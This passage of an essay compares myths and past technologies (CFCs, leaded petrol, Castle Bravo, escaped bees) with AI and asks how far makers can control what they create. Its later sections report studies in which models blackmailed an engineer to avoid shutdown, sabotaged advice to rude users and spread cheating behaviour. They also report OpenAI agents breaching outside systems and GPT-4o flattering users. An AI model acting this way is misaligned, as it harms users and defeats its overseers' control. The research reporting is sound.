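| Lucian's pestle and Goethe's broom | Tireless work | Literal obedience | Only the master can |
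| Shelley's creature | Strength, speed and endurance | Neglect and rejection | Victor can't, but the creature says he will kill himself |
| Butler's machines | Power and speed of improvement | Human dependence | Perhaps, if people act at once |
| Čapek's robots | Cheap and efficient work | Mass production, arming and revolt | No |

Nearly all of these stories are about control, and they have little bearing on the claim that a maker cannot make something better than itself. Most of the creations surpass their makers only in strength or stamina. Shelley's creature is clever, but she does not present him as a greater mind than Victor. Only Butler describes successors that might surpass people in general.

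The stories have different morals. Hesiod concludes that nobody can escape the will of Zeus. Shelley's plot suggests that makers owe something to what they make. Butler advises destroying the machines, but when Victor Frankenstein does roughly that to his second creature, the results are terrible.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

In his 1960 essay in *Science*, Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to explain why people need to know in advance how to stop a fast machine. If the apprentice had needed to search his master's books for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

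He then named two more stories. In one, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The other is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, in which a dried paw grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and the company is offering £200 as consolation. The parents wish their son alive again, hear knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

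In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener drew his main lesson from "The Monkey's Paw", in which magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation, including machines that learn, to follow instructions just as literally. In his example, an army programs a machine to win a war game. The machine will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if this exterminates its own side, unless somebody has included survival in the definition of victory.

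A creation can do harm without malice. Wiener thought disaster was likely whenever two very different agents worked together and one had only an incomplete account of what the other wanted. People usually avoid this by checking their progress and turning back if they don't like where they are going. They can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

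The genie is a poor example of his point. It maliciously wants to kill the fisherman, who survives by playing on its vanity to get it back into the jar. The monkey's paw is a better example but still imperfect, because Jacobs was writing a horror story and chose the worst way for the family to get £200, through the son's death. Very few of the many ways to get £200 involve a death, so a machine that was merely indifferent to the son would usually have left him alive.

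The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a much better example of a creation that escapes its creator than the wish for £200 in "The Monkey's Paw". The wish is complete once the money arrives, but the broom has no instruction to stop when the tub is full. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory likewise has no instruction to stop when it has made enough bottles, so both can do great harm without any malice.

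### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer and biochemist, thought such stories had taught people an irrational fear of robots, which he called the "Frankenstein complex". By the time he began writing about robots, around 1940, he was tired of plots in which a robot destroys its maker. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that knowledge has dangers but that people should not give it up because of them. People put hilts on knives and banisters on staircases, he reasoned, and engineers would build safety into robots too.

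In Isaac Asimov's stories, engineers build three laws into every robot's brain. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

Asimov's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines must turn on their makers because Frankenstein's creature did. It is a weaker answer to Wiener, who never said machines would hate people. It is easy to put a hilt on a knife because everyone knows which end cuts, but the dangers of a machine may be harder to foresee. Many of Asimov's own plots depend on robots following instructions in ways nobody intended. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an angry man tells a robot to lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking robots, and its makers, who have weakened its first law, have great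 trouble finding it.

Asimov also assumed that engineers could write a law directly into a robot's brain, which developers of trained neural networks can't do.

### Whether stories are evidence

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* objects to arguing from fiction. A writer makes up both the machine and what it does, so a film about killer robots is not evidence of how real robots would behave. He thought such films affect people's judgement even though they know this. When a discussion begins with *The Terminator*, people argue about how far reality will differ from that one very detailed future instead of starting with what they know. Yudkowsky thinks AI is extremely dangerous, so he did not mean this as reassurance.

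Even true stories would mislead readers if writers preferred disasters. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 inventions end in disaster, and that writers tell the stories of half the disasters but only 1% of the other inventions. Readers will then hear about 5 disasters and roughly 10 successes. They may conclude that a third of inventions end in disaster, when the true share is 1%. Readers of fiction can't correct this figure, because the stories aren't drawn from a set of real inventions.

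Some stories describe successful creations, though people seldom mention them in arguments about technology. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his ivory statue of a woman. Venus brings her to life, and she and Pygmalion marry and have a child. In Homer's *Iliad*, Hephaestus has golden servants who can think and speak. They help him walk and give him no trouble. Anyone who treats old stories as a record of what happens to makers would have to count these too.

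A better defence of the stories is that they can describe failures for engineers to look for. A story is useful for this if the danger remains without the magic. A broom that becomes two brooms when chopped up needs magic. But without any magic, someone can start a process they don't know how to stop, an off switch can become harder to reach as a machine grows, and managers like Čapek's can keep selling a dangerous product because customers want it. The stories don't show how likely these failures are, but testing for one takes little effort and doesn't require believing the stories.

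Stories are also good evidence about what people hope for and fear. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction that imagine intelligent machines. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
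| Living much longer | Losing one's identity or humanity |
| Being free from work | Becoming useless |
| Having machines fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Gaining power over others | Machines turning against people |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope depends on people controlling the machines, and turns into its paired fear as that control becomes doubtful. This fits the sorcerer's apprentice, who is delighted with the broom until he finds he can't stop it. Revolt is only one of the four fears, so "machines will turn on us" is a poor summary of what people have imagined.

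They also suggest that even stories that are far from the real technology can influence how people develop and regulate AI. With Kate Coughlan, they asked a representative sample of about 1,000 people in Britain about the eight ideas. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. But the survey doesn't show that stories caused the concern, since people who are already worried may be the ones who write and enjoy worrying stories.

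### Whether stories change how AI behaves

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and essays about how AI might deceive people. A model might learn from these that AI systems lie and resist being switched off, and then act that way when someone asks it to be an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a language model, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed, along with unfavourable descriptions of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction.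 These documents made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some of the situations resembled those in the artificial documents, and others came from separate sources. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

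| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so extra text about bad AI only moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. It made no difference in the other situations. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, and adding good examples had by far the largest. The filter removed safety research and news as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from stories.

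After further training to be a helpful assistant, the model that had read the extra documents about bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in later training. The model that had read about good AI still did best. When both it and the ordinary model were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These were small models choosing between two written options, and a larger one that can use real software might behave differently.

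Anthropic has looked for the effect in its own commercial models. In fictional test scenarios, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, but that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do, and that it most likely learned these expectations from science fiction. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on new stories about AI systems that behaved well. The model misbehaved significantly less afterwards, even though the stories were not specifically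 about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) emphasises the role of fiction, but good stories could help even if bad stories had not caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so didn't teach the model how to behave when acting by itself with software tools. Training without stories also worked very well. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gave users careful advice about ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

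A story can affect a model without mentioning AI. In an experiment described in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice to other people. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. When the researchers instead used 6,000 stories without any sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

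Models also picked up some characters' habits more readily than others'. In stories for another test, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the model was more likely to talk about bees. *Story Imprinting* attributes this to the model being more like the helpful characters. If that is right, a story about a polite and useful assistant who turns on people may do more harm than one about an obvious monster. But the researchers trained the model on thousands of very similar stories, and one novel in a library's worth of text may have much less influence.

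Good documents may not protect a model against everything either. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests began to behave badly in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues could stop the bad behavior from spreading by using documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on artificial documents did not stop it. Tice and colleagues also tried their good examples against the same kind of problem, without success.

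## Past technologies whose effects their makers did not foresee

The history of technology is better evidence than myths like that of Prometheus. Some inventions had effects that surprised everyone, including their makers. Others did harm that somebody had predicted before they went on sale. These cases are poor evidence that makers cannot foresee what their inventions will do, because the makers could have known.

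### Merton's causes and Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not expect. He gave five causes. People may not know enough, and finding out more isn't always worth the time. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else their action will do, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act from duty without thinking about consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Merton thought Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped create the labour movement that prevented it.

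Merton also warned that an unforeseen result need not be bad, and that people's later accounts of what they intended are unreliable. His example was a rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was simply dismounting. Makers can also claim afterwards that nobody could have known about a danger, so it is worth checking when the danger was first known.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). His example was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they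 threw up from untarred roads.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to change partly because groups with an interest in keeping it form around it. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply if something went wrong.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an American engineer working for General Motors, and his colleagues made a substitute that did not burn and was not poisonous. It was one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its safety to an audience of chemists by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

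CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, and this is also why they damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy something like 100,000 molecules of ozone.

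Nobody could have worked out in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The first good theory of how ozone forms in the stratosphere appeared only in 1930, and chemists had no instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the open air until the British scientist James Lovelock invented one in the 1950s. In 1973 Lovelock reported finding a CFC in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica, but he missed the danger and wrote that such compounds were "no conceivable hazard".

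Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published a warning about the danger a year later. They expected the ozone to thin gradually and did not foresee the worst of the damage. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above one of its stations had fallen by about a third each spring. Reactions on icy clouds speed up the loss.

### Rutherford and Szilard

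People can be too quick to say that nobody could have foreseen a technology's effects. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason, because physicists were then splitting atoms by firing particles at them, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

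Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split two more, and nobody would have to keep firing particles. After 80 doublings, 2⁸⁰ atoms would have split, about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

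Szilard did not know which element would work, and the first ones he tried failed. Two chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he had assumed that there was no other.

Szilard foresaw the bomb but could not control it. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons from uranium, but a group in Paris published anyway. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman.

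### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the predicted yield was equivalent to 6 to 7 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 million. That was 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout covered 7,000 square miles. *The Bravo Accident* reports that 239 islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen received significant doses of radiation.

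The usual explanation is that physicists made a mistake about lithium. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of it, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Physicists knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron hits it. They supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although it can also produce tritium when a fast neutron hits it. This explanation, which appears in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own documents, makes the bomb a clear example of a technology its makers did not fully understand.

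It is also false, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different software. The error does not seem to have come from scientists' limited knowledge of lithium-7, although they did know very little about it at the time. Their estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations and say it may never be fully understood.

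The unexpected yield was not the main reason that fallout reached the islands either. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes another test in the series that yielded only 7 megatons. Its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread almost as widely as Bravo's, so a Bravo of the expected size would have contaminated the islands too. Eleven days before Bravo, Los Alamos had also sent the scientists in charge an upper limit that allowed for a yield as large as 15 megatons. Los Alamos described this limit as "not expected" but told them to allow for it in their safety plans.

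The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission publicly blamed a change in the wind for the fallout from the 1954 Bravo test. But the test organisers' memorandum, Joint Task Force Seven's *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), quoted by Kunkle and Ristvet, calls the forecast "essentially correct". The predicted wind direction was off by about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, a normal error. At midnight before the test, the forecasters' most pessimistic case had winds blowing towards the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. They calculated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to get there and concluded that none should arrive. The task force moved its ships 50 miles further out to sea but left the islanders at home, although the navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before the tests of 1946.

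Kunkle and Ristvet defend the forecasters, and may be biased towards the people who ran the test because one of them worked for Los Alamos. But their account makes the decision to go ahead harder to excuse. The organisers had a warning about the yield and a forecast that pointed towards Rongelap, and they could have moved the islanders first. In work quoted by the Nuclear Museum, experts at the National Cancer Institute projected that fallout might account for 55% of all cancers among the people exposed on Rongelap.

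### The bees of Rio Claro

In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to Rio Claro in southern Brazil. European bees did badly in the tropics, and he hoped to breed a gentler bee that would make plenty of honey there. He knew African bees defend their nests fiercely, so he fitted the hives with grids that worker bees could pass through but the larger queens could not. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the grids, apparently thinking they were unnecessary, and 26 swarms left with their queens.

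The escaped bees bred with the European bees already living in the Americas, and most of the offspring kept the African bees' aggressiveness. In October 1990 they reached Texas, about 7,700 kilometres from Rio Claro in a straight line, after advancing by an average of more than 200 kilometres a year. They have killed perhaps a thousand people.

Nobody could have recalled the 26 swarms after the first few seasons. Even if the number of colonies had only doubled every year, there would have been 27 million after 20 years. Kerr had foreseen the danger and taken a precaution against it, but he made the mistake of relying on a single barrier that anyone could remove. The story also supports Merton's point about unforeseen results, because Brazilian beekeepers learned to manage the new bees, came to prefer them, and now produce far more honey than before.

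### Leaded petrol

Seven years before he worked on CFCs, Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops it from "knocking", or burning at the wrong moment and damaging the engine. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from February 1923. General Motors sold the additive as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

Doctors had known for about two thousand years that lead is poisonous. "Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'", Herbert Needleman and David Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, takes its quoted phrase from the Greek physician Dioscorides, who wrote in the first century AD. In October 1922, before leaded petrol first went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could seriously threaten public health. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the average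 street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had tested this. Within weeks he was taking a long rest to recover from lead poisoning.

In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after breathing fumes from tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980. A government committee examined 252 men over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

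General Motors engineers knew that adding alcohol to petrol stopped knocking, as tetraethyl lead did, but the company could not patent alcohol. It could control the sale of tetraethyl lead, and a few grams were enough for a gallon of petrol.

The makers of leaded petrol could not have foreseen all its effects. The early warnings were about lead poisoning with visible symptoms, and researchers did not find good evidence until the 1970s that much smaller amounts of lead lower children's intelligence. But the makers had enough warning to test the air in a few streets before they sold the product, and they had a financial reason not to investigate closely. Leaded petrol is therefore much stronger evidence about makers' incentives than about their ability to foresee harm.

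| Technology | First use | First serious warning | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1987, by treaty |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1996 in the United States, 2021 in the last country |
| Castle Bravo | 1 March 1954 | 18 February 1954 | 1963, by a treaty against tests in the atmosphere |
| African bees in Brazil | 1956 | Before Kerr imported them | None that worked |

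These dates do not fit Collingridge's dilemma very well. Scientists learned of the harm from CFCs 44 years late, when refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world depended on them, yet governments agreed to limit them just 13 years later. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before there was an industry to protect, yet Americans burned it in cars for over 70 years. Change is harder once people rely on a product, but how hard depends a great deal on who would lose money and whether they have something else to sell.

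### Dangers that people checked first

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nitrogen until all the air had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this could not happen. In 1946 a full report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained that, at any temperature a bomb could produce, hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

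The calculation was right, although physicists of the same generation got the yield of Castle Bravo badly wrong twelve years later. It was an easier prediction because physicists only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, so a wide enough margin could absorb their errors, whereas forecasting a yield means getting a number right. But a margin gives no protection against a reaction that nobody has thought of, and the report recommended more work because the argument was complicated and good measurements were lacking. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs.

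Biologists were more cautious in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume.

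The scientists matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments. The US government issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety grew.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. That may be because the precautions worked, or because the experiments were never very dangerous. The later relaxation of the rules suggests that many of the experiments carried little risk. Asilomar shows that makers can stop voluntarily and then start again under rules. Conditions favoured a pause, because the field was small, few of the scientists had products to sell, and stopping delayed their work by months without threatening their livelihoods.

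### How far the Montreal Protocol restored control

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs and other ozone-destroying substances, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared.

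The treaty let people control production again, but they could not recall what they had already released. A molecule of CFC-12, the refrigerant that Midgley breathed in, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average. About 45% of the CFC-12 released in 1987 (e^(−79/100)) will still be there in 2066.

The ozone layer's recovery is uneven from year to year. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to 王 (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. More ozone was lost in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes this to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track. But space debris and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research reported in *Repair delayed* (2026),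 from the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat per ton as carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons as well.

The treaty was easier to enforce than a treaty against Kerr's bees would have been, because a few companies made most of the CFCs, those companies could sell substitutes, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 air measurements showed that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Above all, CFCs do not reproduce, so stopping production eventually stops the harm.

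### The inventions that nobody writes about

Historians prefer to write about disasters, so anyone who reads only about CFCs, leaded petrol and killer bees will get a gloomy view of invention. Thomas Midgley held more than 100 patents, but few people could name anything he worked on besides leaded petrol and CFCs.

People also rarely notice precautions that work. After Bravo succeeded, the scientists in charge cancelled another test in the series because its design was obsolete, even though the bomb was already assembled on site. Kunkle and Ristvet report that it might have been the most powerful American device ever tested, but most people who have heard of Bravo have never heard of the cancelled test.

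History can also make risks look smaller than they were. If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to write about it. Every historical record therefore shows zero disasters that killed everyone, however large the risk was. People have to check the physics to learn whether the physicists had a wide margin of safety, because they can't infer it from their own survival.

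### Alleged false alarms

To judge how much weight a warning deserves, one also needs to know how often warnings are wrong. Critics of regulation say this happens all the time. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific evidence. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the supposed danger, and later evidence must have shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the danger was not real. Their list of verdicts adds up like this:

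| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Damage to the ozone layer is on the list because a book published in 1994, nine years after the discovery of the ozone hole, dismissed it. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk.

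One of the four genuine false alarms, over swine flu, caused deaths. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford ordered vaccines for the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 recipients. The other false alarms were a label warning that saccharin might cause cancer, American limits on irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease did as much damage as it had the year before.

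Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and the total depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 88 would be false alarms instead of 4. The vaccine scare does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, though many frightened parents refused it. Adding all 11 cases in which no government acted would raise the total from 36 to 47, more than half. That would be too many, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The verdicts can also go out of date. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

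The 88 cases are also a biased sample of warnings, because they come mostly from a few writers who were arguing against regulation. The review is therefore better evidence about those writers' accuracy than about how often regulators overreact. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored, but they did not count the ignored dangers. The agency's first volume of case histories can't supply that count, because its editors chose only cases in which people failed to act on a warning. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable, which suggests that such cases are uncommon but doesn't measure how often they occur.

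### How often makers lose control

CFCs show that competent makers can fail to foresee a serious harm because the science needed to predict it does not yet exist, and the bees show that a creation can spread too far to be recalled. Cases like these can also show what made a failure worse, such as reliance on a single removable barrier or a patent worth protecting. They can't show how often makers lose control, because that would require also counting the inventions that might have escaped but did not.

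Someone could estimate how often makers lose control of their inventions by picking inventions at random from old patent records and tracing what became of each, but even this would miss rare failures. If makers lost control of 3% of inventions, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing no such case. Finding none in a sample of that size would therefore be fairly good evidence only that the true rate is below 3%. With many thousands of inventions each year, a much lower rate would still regularly produce disasters.

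The researcher would also have to decide what to count as a loss of control. Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but governments could have banned it at any time between 1923 and 2021, so they failed to use their control rather than losing it. The organisers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had full control of the bomb until they fired it, but they could not control the fallout. An average over all inventions would also combine products that a manufacturer can recall, such as a faulty toaster, with things that nobody can recall, such as a swarm of bees.

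## Whether the comparison with stories and past technologies fits AI

An average over things as different as toasters and swarms of bees would reveal little about AI, so people who argue from history usually pick one precedent and reason by analogy. They argue that some earlier thing had certain features and turned out badly, and that AI has the same features, so it will probably turn out badly too. The argument is only as strong as the link between those features and the bad result. If a drug damages the liver, for example, a doctor should worry about another drug that the body breaks down in the same way, but not about one that merely comes in a pill of the same colour.

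A precedent can be a good guide to some questions about AI and a poor guide to others, because differences, like similarities, matter only when they bear on the question being asked. For example, CFCs are gases and AI models are long lists of numbers. That difference has no bearing on whether a company will resist bad news about its product, but it matters a lot to whether anyone can get the product back.

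### Five features that affect control

Something pursues goals, in the sense that matters here, if it tries another way when the first fails, whether or not it is conscious. A barrier that would hold a gas may not hold something that keeps looking for gaps. Makers who can recall a creation can undo a mistake, and they will know they need to if its harm shows early. People who profit from a product have a reason to doubt warnings about it, as the makers of leaded petrol did. Makers who can inspect their creation may find a fault before it hurts anyone.

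| Example | Pursues goals? | Can its makers recall it? | How soon harm shows | Who profits from continuing | Can its makers inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant (CFC-12) | No | They can stop production, but not retrieve the gas | After decades | Manufacturers, until they can sell a substitute | Yes, the molecule is simple |
| Escaped African bee | Yes, it defends its nest and breeds | No | Within months | Nobody at first, beekeepers later | They can watch it but not redesign it |
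| Bomb test (Castle Bravo) | No | Not after firing | Within hours, with cancers years later | A government that wants the weapon | Yes, every part |
| AI model on its maker's servers | To some extent, especially when it works alone with software | Yes, unless somebody has copied it | Within days if users notice, otherwise unknown | The company, its investors and its customers | They can read every number but explain only some |
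| AI model anyone can download | The same | No | The same, but the maker may never hear of it | Also every business that builds on it | The same, and outsiders can look too |

None of the refrigerant, the bee and the bomb matches an AI model in every column. Being able to inspect something also doesn't guarantee that its makers can predict its effects. The people who made Bravo and the first CFCs knew exactly what they had made, but did not foresee what it would do. Similarly, even if a model's makers fully understood its inner workings, they would not know from that what half a billion people will do with it.

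AI makers don't have a complete account of the AI they make. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts his reflections under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand".

Older technologies are the worst guide to AI where goals are concerned. Kerr's bees got out because a visitor took the grids off their hives. Software agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can find a way out without human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and that in July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI then suspended the training in which its most capable models learn to use tools. The company could still stop its agents, but only after they had entered other people's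 computers.

### The flattering GPT-4o

The clearest case of a maker recalling an AI model happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements.

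OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It is hard to think of a physical product withdrawn from so many people in a day.

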